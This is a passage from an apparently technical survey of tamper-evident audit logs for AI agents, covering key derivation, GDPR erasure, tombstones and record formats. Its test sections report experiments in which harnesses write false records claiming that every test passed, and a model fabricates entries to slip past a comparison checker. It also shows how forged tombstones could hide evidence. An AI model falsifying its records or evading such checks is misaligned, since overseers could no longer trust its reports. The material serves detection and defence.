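Figuera requires tokens with at least 128 bits of randomness, which prevents outsiders from guessing them. Figuera also suggests private information retrieval, a computationally demanding technique for querying a database without revealing the query. It would keep the log's operator from learning which receipts the owner looks up, but the bank could still download the public log and search it. Using a separate token for each service would help more. The owner would have to keep and look up every token,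 which is little work for twenty services.

The timing of an agent's actions also reveals information. In Emirdag's format, the agent's identifier, the time of each action and a sequence number stay readable even to someone who cannot open the payload. The difference between two sequence numbers shows how much activity occurred between them. If a company's contract-drafting agent suddenly works through three nights, a competitor with access to this data might suspect a takeover. Emirdag warns of such inferences and asks log operators to restrict access to the metadata as strictly as access to the content, which is possible only if the log is private.

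In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the records also show tool names and times, but only the epoch roots reach the public blockchain. If the recorder anchors a root after every hundred events, the time between anchors still shows how fast the agent is working. Anchoring at fixed times would hide this.

### Opening some events and not others

Encrypted payloads are useful to an auditor only if the operator can open the relevant ones without opening the rest. The Flight Recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues does this with keys derived from one another. The operator holds a single master secret and computes a key for each epoch t, then a key for each event i in that epoch:

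K_t = HKDF(master, epoch identifier)

k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, event identifier)

HKDF is a standard function that turns a secret and a label into a new key. The same secret and label always give the same key, and nobody can work out the secret from the key.

If an auditor is investigating three events out of a thousand, the operator gives her three event keys. She decrypts the three payloads and checks them against their records and the anchored root. These keys do not help her decrypt the other 997.

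This protection works only if the operator is allowed to choose which keys to hand over. The event identifiers are in the records, so anyone who gets an epoch key can compute every event key in that epoch. If the three events are in different epochs of 100 events each and a court orders the operator to surrender the epoch keys, 300 payloads become readable. The master secret would make every payload readable. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme protects the remaining events in a cooperative audit but not against compelled disclosure.

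Smaller key groups reduce how much an order exposes. The operator could derive one key for every ten events while still anchoring every hundred, and the same order would then expose 30 payloads. With an independent random key for every event, there would be no group key to demand. A court could still order the operator to hand over all the individual keys, but having more keys, each covering fewer events, makes it easier for the operator to argue for a narrower order.

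Encryption also doesn't stop someone from guessing a payload and checking the guess against its hash, because the Flight Recorder hashes the unencrypted payload without adding a secret random value. Each payload describes the whole event, including the result and the approval, which makes it fairly hard to guess, but an employee who knows most of those details may have to guess only the remaining one.

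An event key decrypts the whole payload. To show an auditor the amount of a payment but not the payee, the harness can commit to each field separately and combine the commitments in a small Merkle tree. To reveal one of eight fields, the operator sends the field's value, the random value used in its commitment, and three hashes. The random value and hashes add 128 bytes.

### The price of proofs that hide the content

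Zero-knowledge proofs go further and show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. An operator could prove, for example, that a payment was below £1,000 without revealing the amount. Zhou measured two tools of this kind on an Apple M2:

| Method | What it proves in Zhou's system | Time to create | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signatures | An agent's certificate is valid, with everything visible | not part of the test | 0.097 ms |
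| BBS+ | The same, with 6 of 16 attributes visible | 14.66 ms | 13.80 ms |
| Groth16, outputs of 1,024 characters | Two hidden outputs match closely enough | 173.86 ms | 1.28 ms |
| Groth16, outputs of 4,096 characters | The same | 750.33 ms | 1.28 ms |

BBS+ is a signature scheme that lets the holder of a signed document show selected parts of it and prove statements about the rest. Groth16 can prove much more general statements, but it requires translating each statement into a long list of simple equations. Zhou's smaller Groth16 proof uses 19,238 equations and the larger one about 73,000.

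At these speeds, 1,000 BBS+ proofs take about 15 seconds to create, and 1,000 Groth16 proofs take between 3 and 12.5 minutes. An agent that waits for a proof after every action would be noticeably delayed. The delay hardly matters in an audit, where the operator creates proofs only for the events in question. Zhou also expects the Groth16 proofs to be created in the background.

Neither tool has been applied to log entries here, though. Zhou's BBS+ proofs are about an agent's certificate. The Groth16 proofs show that an agent's recorded output resembles the output of a second run, but not that the declared model produced the second run. A proof about a log entry would also have to show that the hidden payload matches the hash in the record. Expressing SHA-256 commonly takes around 27,000 equations for every 64 bytes, so a 500-byte payload would need about 216,000. If proving time grows in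 proportion to the number of equations, as it roughly does between Zhou's two sizes, one proof would take more than two seconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave such proofs to future work.

Zhou's Groth16 proofs also convince only the auditor they were made for. This restriction is meant to stop a dishonest agent from looking for a lenient auditor, but it also prevents the auditor from using the proof to convince a court. For a dispute between companies, the operator would need an ordinary Groth16 proof that anyone can check. Groth16 also requires a separate setup for each type of statement. Each setup produces a secret, and anyone who keeps it can forge proofs, so the operator should not run the setup alone.

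### The right to erasure

Even when access to a payload is restricted, a person may want it erased. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have their personal data erased without undue delay, for instance when the data are no longer needed or the person withdraws consent. Companies normally have one month to respond to a request, and they must delete data they no longer need even if nobody asks.

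The right to erasure has exceptions. A company may keep data that it needs to meet a legal obligation, such as a logging duty, or to establish or defend a legal claim. It can therefore refuse to erase the record of a disputed payment. Keeping every payload for ten years in case someone sues is much harder to justify.

Many audit trails were designed to make deletion impossible. In Zhang's PunkGo, each event contains its payload, and nobody can change or remove an event through the kernel once it is logged. The GDPR doesn't apply to people who run the software for purely private purposes, but it does cover a freelancer whose agent reads clients' emails. Emirdag's draft also forbids the log's operator from deleting records, but leaves the operator to work out how to handle erasure.

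Under the EDPB's blockchain guidelines, finalized in July 2026, using a blockchain does not excuse a company from honoring erasure requests. The 2025 draft said companies must be able to make personal data on a blockchain anonymous when someone validly requests erasure, including by deleting any data stored elsewhere that would identify the person indirectly, according to heise's *Right to erasure*. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports that the final version made few changes.

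Part of these guidelines does not apply to a log that one company keeps for itself, but the EDPB suggests the same protective measures for it. For public anchors, the EDPB tells organizations to favor permissioned blockchains, where an authority decides who may take part, unless they have well-documented reasons not to. An operator who follows Bindschaedler and colleagues in using a blockchain open to anyone, because disputes may arise without an agreed third party, should document that reason. The anchoring address can also be personal data if it identifies an individual, so a person who anchors a log under her own key publishes a lasting record of when her agent was active.

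### Erasing data by destroying keys

An operator may be unable to delete every copy of a payload, because some are on backup tapes or with a storage provider. With crypto-erasure, the operator doesn't have to find every copy. It encrypts each payload from the start and later destroys the key, which makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once.

The Flight Recorder's derived keys make erasure harder. If a customer asks the payment company to erase event 42 in epoch 7 and the operator deletes that event's key, anyone with the epoch key can compute it again, because the event's identifier is still in the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the operator must destroy the epoch key or re-encrypt it. But the epoch key is itself derived from the master secret, so anyone with that secret can recompute the epoch key after it is deleted.

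To erase one event for good, the operator would have to compute the keys of all the other events, save them under a new secret and destroy the old master secret. For a log of 100,000 events, that is 99,999 keys, or only about 3.2 MB, but a mistake could make the whole archive unreadable.

Giving each payload its own independent random key avoids the problem, since deleting a key affects only that payload. At 32 bytes each, the keys would add 16 MB a day to the fleet's storage. Using one random key per customer would take less space and let the operator erase everything about a customer in one step. However, a payload that concerns two customers would have to be split so that erasing one customer's data didn't also erase the other's.

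Destroying the key achieves little if the record still contains a plain hash of an identity number. An attacker can still recover the number from the hash in 0.037 seconds, without the encrypted payload. If the record instead contains a commitment, and r is inside the encrypted payload, destroying the key also makes r unreadable, so nobody can test guesses against the commitment. This works only if the harness generates r at random, because the operator could recompute an r derived from a master secret.

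Erasure has to cover copies of keys as well as copies of payloads. The operator has to remove the key from its own backups, but an auditor who received the key may still have both it and the payload. A Sello owner has even less control because she cannot delete individual receipts from the public log. She can only destroy her private key, which makes every receipt encrypted to it unreadable.

Encryption can also fail years later. Privacy World's *From Blocks to Rights* (2025) notes that the EDPB still considers encrypted personal data to be personal data. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) reports the board's warning that deleting a key protects data only until someone breaks the encryption. Operators should therefore also delete the encrypted payloads wherever possible, and never put them on a public blockchain, because they can't be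 deleted from it.

### Keeping a chain checkable after a deletion

Sometimes the record itself contains personal data, such as an email address in an error message. Deleting the record would break the chain, so Sharif's design replaces it with a tombstone, a stub that marks its place. The tombstone keeps the original record's identifier, time, hash and link to the previous record, and adds the date and reason for the deletion.

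Suppose the operator replaces record 2 in the payment agent's log with a tombstone that stores h2, the hash of the original record. Record 3 still contains h2, which doesn't match the tombstone's own hash, so the checker compares it with the hash stored in the tombstone. These match, and the checker accepts the chain and continues.

An intruder can use the same mechanism to hide evidence. He can replace an incriminating record with a tombstone, copy h2 from record 3 into it and give an erasure request as the reason, and the chain will still pass the check. Signatures do not prevent this in Sharif's draft. The tombstone keeps the original record's signature, which no longer matches the changed content, so a checker that accepts genuine tombstones has to ignore the mismatch and would accept forged ones too.

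The remedy is to add a signed record to the end of the chain for each deletion, containing the tombstone's hash and the approver's name. A checker can then reject any tombstone that lacks one. The approval should come from someone other than the log's operator, or at least be signed with a separate key, because the operator may have the strongest motive to delete evidence.

Sharif says that a tombstone removes all personal data from the record, but this is doubtful if the original contained a plain hash. Suppose record 2 described a lookup by identity number. The tombstone contains the record's identifier and time, and neighboring records contain the agent, its version and the session. An attacker who knows or can infer the remaining fields can rebuild the whole record for each possible number, hash it and compare the hash with h2. Because the record is longer than the arguments alone, trying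 a billion numbers takes about half a second. If the attacker must also try a thousand possible call durations, it takes about seven minutes. Deleting h2 from the tombstone would not help, since record 3 also contains it.

An operator can delete a record from a Merkle tree and keep only its leaf hash. Proofs for the remaining records still work without a tombstone, because they need only that hash, not the deleted record. But an attacker can test guesses about the deleted record by hashing them and comparing the results with the leaf hash.

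It is better to design the record so that nobody has to delete it. If it holds only a commitment and harmless metadata, the operator can erase the payload, the random value r and the key without changing the chain. Tombstones are then needed only for mistakes.

### Whether a leftover hash is personal data

After an operator erases someone's data, the audit trail still contains a hash computed from it. Whether the operator may keep the hash depends on whether it is personal data, which the GDPR defines as information relating to a person who can be identified by means reasonably likely to be used.

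The EU's Court of Justice clarified the test in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had sent comments from affected shareholders and creditors to the consulting firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) held that the comments were still personal data. A lower court disagreed because Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the people, as Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* recounts. The Court of Justice held that coded data are not personal for everyone in every case, and that replacing names with codes may be enough to prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, according to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which could still match the codes to names.

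In July 2026 the EDPB published draft guidelines that follow this approach. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another.

There is a strong case for treating a plain hash as personal data. eh.at explains that data falls outside that category only if the chance of identification is insignificant in practice, allowing for means such as decryption, technical analysis and buying additional data. An attack that takes a fraction of a second on a gaming computer is clearly one such means. PPC Land reports that hashes without a salt or key are generally insufficient under the final blockchain guidelines. Sharif's draft also tells companies to look for personal data in their records "even in hashed form". Even if a hash can't be guessed, the time, tool name and customer number in the same record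 may identify the person.

The case against deleting the hash too is strongest when the operator used a commitment and has destroyed both the payload and the random value r. The 32-byte hash is then indistinguishable from random bytes, and even someone who correctly guesses the payload cannot confirm it. According to Privacy World's summary of the draft blockchain guidelines, commitments hide data securely once the original inputs are gone. For outsiders who see only an anchored root, the link to any person is even weaker. Deleting the hash would damage the evidence about everyone else in the log without giving the person who requested erasure any more privacy.

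| What remains after the erasure | Who could still test a guess | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash of an identity number | Anyone who can read the record | Personal data for almost everyone |
| Commitment, while the operator still has r | The operator and anyone who obtains r | Personal data for the operator, possibly anonymous for others |
| Commitment, after the operator destroys every copy of r and the payload | Nobody | Probably anonymous, if the metadata identify no one |

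These classifications are an interpretation, since *EDPS v SRB* was about written comments, not hashes. The second row is the most uncertain, because an outsider who seems unable to identify anyone today may later obtain r through a lawsuit or a data breach, and the hash could then become personal data for her. The third row depends on there being no remaining copy of r, which nobody can show.

The rules may also change. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* reports that the European Commission has proposed writing parts of the ruling into the GDPR's definition of personal data, and that the EDPB opposed the change. The consultation on the board's draft guidelines ran until October 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). An operator cannot add secret random values to records it has already anchored, so using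 commitments from the start is safer than waiting for the final text.

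## Tests of what a sealed record proves

Hashes, signatures and anchors let an auditor detect almost any later change to a log. But they protect a false record just as well as a true one, and they cannot show that the record is complete. To find missing or invented entries, the auditor needs a second record of the same events, written by someone else.

### Changes made after recording

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, eight spread through the log plus the last two records. They tried four attacks, repeating them as they added each layer of the Flight Recorder. Untouched logs raised no alarms.

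| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Write a second history | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% detection rate means the chain caught edits at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed only the edit to the last record, which has no later record to reveal the change. If edits were made at random positions, the chain would miss about one in 10,000, but an intruder has the most reason to change the newest records, which may show how the break-in happened.

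The Merkle tree closed this gap because the recorder had stored the last record's hash as a leaf when it sealed the epoch. But the test favored the tree. The 10,000 events filled exactly one hundred epochs, so every record was sealed. In a log that stops at event 10,050, the last fifty records have no root unless the recorder closes the epoch early. The simulated attacker also did not change the later links or stored leaves, although a real intruder could recompute both.

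The second history in the table starts like the original and then diverges. Bindschaedler and colleagues made ten such histories with a separate recorder. All ten passed the chain and tree checks, but none of their roots matched the anchored ones.

Agent Trust Infrastructure, which has a signed chain but no anchors, has the same weakness at the end of its log. In a short test by Nguyen and Husain, the verifier detected every change to an existing entry, including a forged signature. It did not detect the deletion of the last entries, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. Anyone with the organization's signing key could also write a different history with valid signatures. An outsider who keeps the latest sequence number and hash, about 40 bytes, could detect both the deletion and the rewritten history.

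### Records that are false from the start

These tests all began with a truthful log. In *Hearsay*, Dai and colleagues tested what happens when the harness writes something false to the log. They used five coding harnesses and fourteen tasks: eight that re-create production failures and six bugs from SWE-bench Verified. Each harness ran every task twice with Claude Sonnet 5 and twice with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three harnesses also ran every task twice with GPT-5.5, bringing the total across all models to 364 runs.

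Dai and colleagues also had language models examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the record. Thirteen kept no log that met even the study's partial standard for an audit record. The other three kept an append-only log, but an outsider still had to trust the harness that wrote it. A model from a second vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and gave partial credit on the remaining one.

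They then added a hash chain to one harness, aider, and made aider write false records during 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a paragraph the model never produced, claiming that every test had passed. All 28 records passed verification, as they should, because the hash chain covers whatever the harness writes.

Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also discards calls with invalid arguments. In the GPT-5.5 runs, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the saved records, affecting 19 of 28 runs. The rejected calls never ran, but an investigator may need to know what the agent tried to do as well as what it did.

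### What readers notice

Dai and colleagues tested whether close reading can reveal a false record. They gave three language models and a panel of twenty people 115 original records and 115 altered copies, each with one entry removed, changed or invented. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions side by side, so the results apply to careful tampering.

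| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Originals called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Even the best of these readers would flag far more genuine records than false ones. If ten records in a thousand were false, then at these rates Claude would flag about five of them along with fifty genuine ones, and Gemini would flag eight or nine along with more than 400 genuine ones.

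The records were still useful for finding out what had gone wrong. Claude named the fault in 91% of runs with the record and in 17% with only the final code. But the models overestimated how well the evidence supported their answers. The share of citations they labeled as resting on something other than the agent's own words was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share found by a mechanical check of the sources.

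### Comparing the record with a second account

A harness has to call the model and act on files and programs, so Dai and colleagues placed a second recorder at those two points. It logs every model request and reply, every process and every file change in a ledger outside the harness. A program then checks the harness's record against the ledger for missing entries and for entries with no match in the ledger, which were invented or rewritten.

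They fixed the comparison rules before collecting the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, then made altered copies of 66 records. The comparison detected 64 of the 66 alterations: 29 of 30 omissions, 16 of 17 rewrites and all 19 inventions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. The missing entries it reported in 15 of them were tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped.

Zero false alarms in 84 records is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3.5%, or up to about 350 false alarms a day for the fleet with 10,000 daily tasks. The rules also need tuning for each harness. In an earlier test on the DeepSeek runs, the comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules set in advance wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 originals. Most of those 37 ended with a tool output that the harness never sent back to the model, so the ledger had no matching entry. Further exemptions reduced the false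 alarms to one.

Dai and colleagues also gave a language model the rules and asked it to fabricate entries that would pass. The original rules missed 35 of 100 fabricated entries, all because of the same gap. After a one-line fix, the rules caught all 50 fabricated entries in a second round, but they also flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness.

The ledger has to cover the agent's actions as well as its conversation with the model. In another experiment, a harness reported a failed test as passed to both the model and the record, so the log of model traffic contained the false result. The ledger also held the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded, and this code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred.

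All of this assumes that the operator does not rewrite the ledger. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger byte for byte. An auditor who can get these copies doesn't have to trust the operator's record of the model traffic, but the copies do not show which programs ran.

The ledger needs at least 1.08 times the storage of the records it checks, because it keeps one copy of each record and the second recorder's entries add 8%. As built, it used 2.78 times the storage of the records, mainly because it kept every version of the log files that two of the harnesses rewrite. For the fleet's 402 GB of text payloads a year, the ledger adds between 434 GB and 1.1 TB, or about $220 to $560 at the CloudWatch price. Routing a model call through the ledger added a median of 1.2 milliseconds, so a run with 1,000 calls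 would take just over a second longer.

Privacy may be the bigger problem. The ledger contains another copy of every prompt and reply, so the operator has to restrict access to it and include it when handling every erasure request.

### Why signatures cannot show completeness

Even with better cryptography, an auditor would still need a second account of events. Zhao (2026) proves this with a simple model in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. In the model, the audited party writes and signs its own log, and may leave out actions but never invents them. Independent parties, such as a bank or a mail server, accurately record whatever passes through them. An auditor reads the available records and decides whether a claim is supported, contradicted or undecidable. The auditor's decision rule is sound if it never classifies a false claim as supported or a true one as contradicted.

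Suppose the payment company claims that its agent screened every payee in March. Two histories are possible:

- History A: the agent made three transfers, screened all three payees and logged everything.
- History B: the agent did the same, but also made a fourth transfer without screening, and the log has no entry for it.

The agent's log, signatures, hash chain and anchored roots are identical in both histories, so an auditor who sees only these must reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in history B and "contradicted" would be wrong in history A, so the only sound verdict is "undecidable". More frequent anchoring would not help, because a root covers only the records that the harness submits. Sequence numbers would not help either, because the recorder numbers only the events it receives.

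The bank's statement distinguishes the two histories, since it lists three transfers in one and four in the other. The proof therefore applies only where an unrecorded violation would leave no trace in any independent record. The proof assumes that the company never invents entries, but it would hold without that assumption, since the two histories would look just as alike if the company could invent them.

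Disproving a claim takes less evidence than supporting it. Zhao gives the hypothetical example of a firm that says a person approves every external email. Its policy requires a prior approval, stored on a separate server, that names the recipient and the attachment. The mail gateway shows that the agent sent an email with an attachment, but the server's complete log contains no approval for it. The agent's own log shows only that someone clicked "confirm" in its chat window. This one email contradicts the firm's claim, even if other records are missing.

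In the same case, the gateway shows four external emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log lists three and passes verification. Comparing the two records reveals the discrepancy but can't establish whether the agent sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account.

The same limit applies to signed statements about how agents produced a piece of software. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that a valid signature shows who signed a statement, but not whether the statement is true or complete.

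### Whom each remedy requires one to trust

Each remedy replaces trust in the harness with trust in someone else:

| Remedy | Whom the auditor must trust | What it covers | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts from called services | The services, and the public log to return every receipt | Calls to participating services | 0.45 ms and 467 bytes per call |
| Outside ledger | Whoever runs the ledger, with the model provider as a partial check | Model traffic, programs and file changes | 1.2 ms per model call and 1.08 to 2.78 times the records' storage |
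| Recorder on attested hardware | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the recorder's code | Whatever passes through the recorder | No measurement for an agent recorder |

Receipts such as Sello's are the best choice when the operator is under suspicion, because the operator cannot forge a service's signature. But they cover only calls to outside services. In the logs of GitHub's coding agents, 77% of tool calls were shell interactions or file operations, most of which probably never reach a service that could issue a receipt. A service could also help the operator by signing a false receipt. To detect this, Figuera suggests comparing receipts from several services that took part in the same action.

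An owner also can't tell whether she has received all her receipts. If the log's operator returns only ten of twenty, those ten still pass every check. Figuera suggests downloading the whole log, or sending receipts to several independent logs and querying all of them. Adoption is the larger obstacle, because when Figuera published the design in May 2026, no service was issuing Sello receipts and none had a reason to start.

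An operator can instead block any action that hasn't been recorded. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), a gateway checks each action and writes a record to an append-only store before it lets the action run, so every action it admits has a record. An outsider still has to trust that the operator runs the gateway as described and that the agent has no other route to its tools.

Attested hardware can provide evidence that the gateway between an agent and its tools is running as described. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that even the machine's administrator cannot read or alter. The processor hashes the program's code when it loads and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. An auditor compares this hash with that of a published, reviewed version of the program. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose this for the gateway but leave it to future work. They warn that someone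 could still compromise the attestation key, or the agent could act through a channel outside the attested area.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a working version of this idea for safety filters. A public wrapper program runs in the isolated area with a developer's private agent inside it. For every user input x and response r, the hardware signs the wrapper's hash and Hash(x, r) together. The user can then check, without seeing the agent's code, that the published filter handled the exchange. An agent recorder could sign each record the same way. IETF's *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* sketches how to link signed action records to hardware evidence. TRACE, a specification developed by AMD, Intel, Microsoft and others, has a similar aim, according to Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes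 on TRACE*.

The hardware proves only which code is running. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that such hardware executes whatever code it receives, which implies that it would run a recorder that omits half the events. Someone therefore has to review the published code. The signature must also come from the hardware itself. In Agent Trust Infrastructure, the agent's host reports which model and prompt it is running, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host could send a false report.

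For calls to web services that issue no receipts, *VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes web proofs, which show that a reply came from a particular server over an encrypted connection. A call with such a proof typically takes less than three times as long as a direct call. At three times as long, a two-second model call would take six seconds, and 1,000 such calls in sequence would add more than an hour. The delay may be acceptable for a trading agent that makes a few decisions a day, but hardly for a coding agent.

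The easiest second record to obtain is often one that already exists. Banks list transfers, mail servers log deliveries and many databases keep their own logs. Zhao recommends naming such an independent record for every kind of consequential action and regularly checking it against the agent's log for actions that appear in only one of them. The comparison works best if both records contain the same identifier for each action. In Zhao's example, one email has no identifier and the approval server has lost its log for that hour, so the auditor cannot tell whether anyone approved the email. A harness can attach a 16-byte identifier to every outgoing request, which adds 8 MB a day for the fleet's 500,000 daily calls.

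## Competing formats, standards and legal requirements

An auditor who wants to compare an agent's log with a bank's receipts needs software that can check both. No finished standard defines what an agent's record must contain. In June 2026 the IETF completed general standards for signing statements and registering them in a log, but all standards specific to agents are still proposals, and the number of proposals is growing. European law will require logs for some agents, but it doesn't prescribe a format or require cryptography.

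### One tool call in two formats

Take the payment agent's call to the sanctions-screening tool. In Sharif's Agent Audit Trail, the call becomes a JSON object with at least twelve fields. In Sello, the protocol by Figuera in which the called service writes the receipt, it becomes a CBOR structure with at least six. Some of the fields correspond:

| Fact | Agent Audit Trail | Sello |
|---|---|---|
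| Kind of action | action_type: "tool_call" | action-type: "tools/call" |
| Arguments | parameters_hash, 64 hexadecimal characters | action-input-hash, 32 raw bytes |
| Tool's answer | response_hash, in a separate record | action-output-hash, in the same receipt |
| Result | outcome: "success" | result-status: "success" |
| Name of the tool | tool_name | No standard field |
| Previous record | prev_hash | None, because a Merkle log keeps the receipts |

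Even if both formats used the same names and values, their bytes would differ. This is the field "outcome" with the value "success" in each encoding, written in hexadecimal:

JSON: 7b 22 6f 75 74 63 6f 6d 65 22 3a 22 73 75 63 63 65 73 73 22 7d

CBOR: a1 67 6f 75 74 63 6f 6d 65 67 73 75 63 63 65 73 73

JSON puts quotation marks (hexadecimal 22) around each word and adds braces and a colon, for a total of 21 bytes. CBOR puts a length before each word (hexadecimal 67 means a text of seven characters) and needs 17 bytes. Because the bytes differ, the two encodings have unrelated SHA-256 hashes.

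The order of the fields can differ too. Canonical JSON sorts them alphabetically, so "action_type" comes before "outcome". Deterministic CBOR usually sorts them by the encoded bytes of their names, which begin with the name's length, so the shorter "outcome" comes first.

Both verifiers fail before comparing hashes. Sharif's parses JSON text, so it fails at the first byte of a Sello receipt. A CBOR reader that receives a canonical Agent Audit Trail record interprets the opening brace, 0x7b, as the start of a text string whose length is in the next eight bytes. Those bytes are a quotation mark and the letters "action_", which the reader decodes as a length of about 2.5 billion gigabytes.

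A programmer could write software that reads both formats, but the software could not transfer a signature from one to the other. Sharif's optional signature covers the canonical JSON record. In Sello, the service signs a header and the encrypted receipt using COSE, the standard for signing CBOR data. The encryption uses fresh random values each time, so nobody can recreate the encrypted bytes from the agent's own record.

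The hashes of the arguments are easier to reconcile, since both formats use SHA-256. The agent's owner can decrypt the receipt, convert the 32 raw bytes to hexadecimal and compare the result with parameters_hash. This works only if both sides turned the arguments into the same bytes before hashing, and Sharif does not specify how to do that for this field. Without a shared rule, two accurate records of the same payment could contain different hashes.

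### Five proposals for an agent's record

Three more proposals show how far the designs diverge. Two build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), the IETF's general framework for registering signed statements in a log. In Emirdag's profile, the company that runs the agent signs a record of each consequential action, and an independent custodian keeps the records. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) describes a narrower receipt that an operator can register in a SCITT log or hand over on its own. In the third proposal, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), a program between the agent and its tools signs a receipt each time it allows or refuses a call.

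| Format | Encoding | Signature | Usual signer | Privacy method | Outside log | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif's Agent Audit Trail | Canonical JSON | Optional, ECDSA P-256 | The agent or a separate recorder | Plain hashes | Optional | Individual draft, expires February 19, 2027 |
| Emirdag's execution profile, April version | Canonical JSON in a COSE envelope | ECDSA P-256 | The agent's operator | Plain hashes and redaction | Required | Individual draft, revised October 12, 2026 |
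| Toraman's action receipt | Canonical JSON, alone or in a COSE envelope | Ed25519 | The issuer that governs the agent's actions | Principal recorded by class | Optional | Individual draft, expires February 16, 2027 |
| Farley's decision receipt | Canonical JSON | Usually Ed25519, others allowed | The program that checks permissions | No prompts or arguments, optional salted commitments | Not part of the format | Individual draft, expires March 2, 2027 |
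| Figuera's Sello | CBOR in a COSE envelope | Ed25519 | The called service | Encryption to the owner | Required | Research paper and prototype |

The formats also divide an agent's work into records differently. Sharif's example of a £500 transfer has six records: the start of the session, the screening call, its answer, the approval, the payment and the end of the session. Emirdag asks for exactly one record per consequential action, with the tool calls listed inside it, so the whole transfer could fit in one record. Farley's program would issue two receipts, one for each tool call it allowed. Sello would also produce two, one from the screening service and one from the payment service, if both took part.

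Differences in who signs a record are harder to reconcile than differences in encoding, because a converter cannot add a signature from a party that never signed. A record signed by the payment company or its proxy is still the company's own account, whatever its format, while a Sello receipt comes from the called service. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) adds an optional second signature by the caller, so that both sides of a call can confirm it.

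### Formats that share an encoding and still disagree

Sharif, Emirdag and Farley all use the same rule for canonical JSON, but each links a record to its predecessor differently:

| Format | Link to the previous record | First record in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Sharif | Hash of the whole previous record, including its signature | The field contains null |
| Farley | Hash of the whole previous receipt, including its signature, with the prefix "sha256:" | The field is missing |
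| Emirdag, April version | A hash computed from four values | The field contains 32 zero bytes |

Emirdag's four values are the hash of the record's content, the previous chain hash, the time and the agent's identifier:

chain_hash = SHA-256(content_hash ‖ prev_chain_hash ‖ time ‖ agent identifier)

For the 34-character identifier in Sharif's example, the hash input is 110 bytes long. All four values are in the header, so a checker can verify the order, the times and the agent without seeing the content. The four values don't include the signature, so if an operator re-signs an old record with a new key, Emirdag's chain stays the same. Farley includes the signature in the hash so that re-signing shows up as a change. Both choices are sensible, but a verifier written for one rejects the other's chain.

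Even a small ambiguity in a single format can make two implementations incompatible. In Emirdag's April version, the content hash covers the canonical JSON as "encoded" in CBOR. A programmer could hash the JSON text alone or include the CBOR length prefix, which takes three bytes for a record of typical size. Either reading produces an internally consistent chain that fails in a verifier that uses the other reading.

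Farley's receipts exist in two layouts, both still in use. The newer one puts the signed content in a separate part called the payload, and the signature covers only that part. The older one puts all the fields at the top level, and the signature covers everything except itself. A verifier that applies the wrong rule rejects genuine receipts, so it has to identify the layout first.

Accented letters cause similar trouble. Unicode can represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two forms look identical but have different bytes. Toraman warns that a verifier's settings for handling such text can change whether it accepts a receipt. A receipt for a payment to someone named René could therefore pass one verifier and fail another that supports the same format.

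Merkle trees have a similar problem. Farley lets an issuer commit to individual fields in a tree and reveal them one at a time. With five fields, the tree joins the first four into one branch and attaches the fifth directly to the root, so the proof for the fifth field contains a single hash. Many programs instead pad the tree to eight leaves, which makes that proof three hashes long. The two methods give the same result for four or eight fields, so a developer who tests only those sizes will not notice the error.

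When a check fails for any of these reasons, the result looks just like tampering. An operator who switches verifiers could wrongly accuse someone of altering a log, and an intruder could blame a real alteration on incompatible software. Test vectors, sample records with known correct results, help distinguish the two cases. Farley publishes a set that includes a tree with five fields and a chain that changes its signature scheme midway. If a verifier passes such a set and still rejects a record, the rejection is much stronger evidence of tampering than one from an untested verifier.

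### What the IETF has finished

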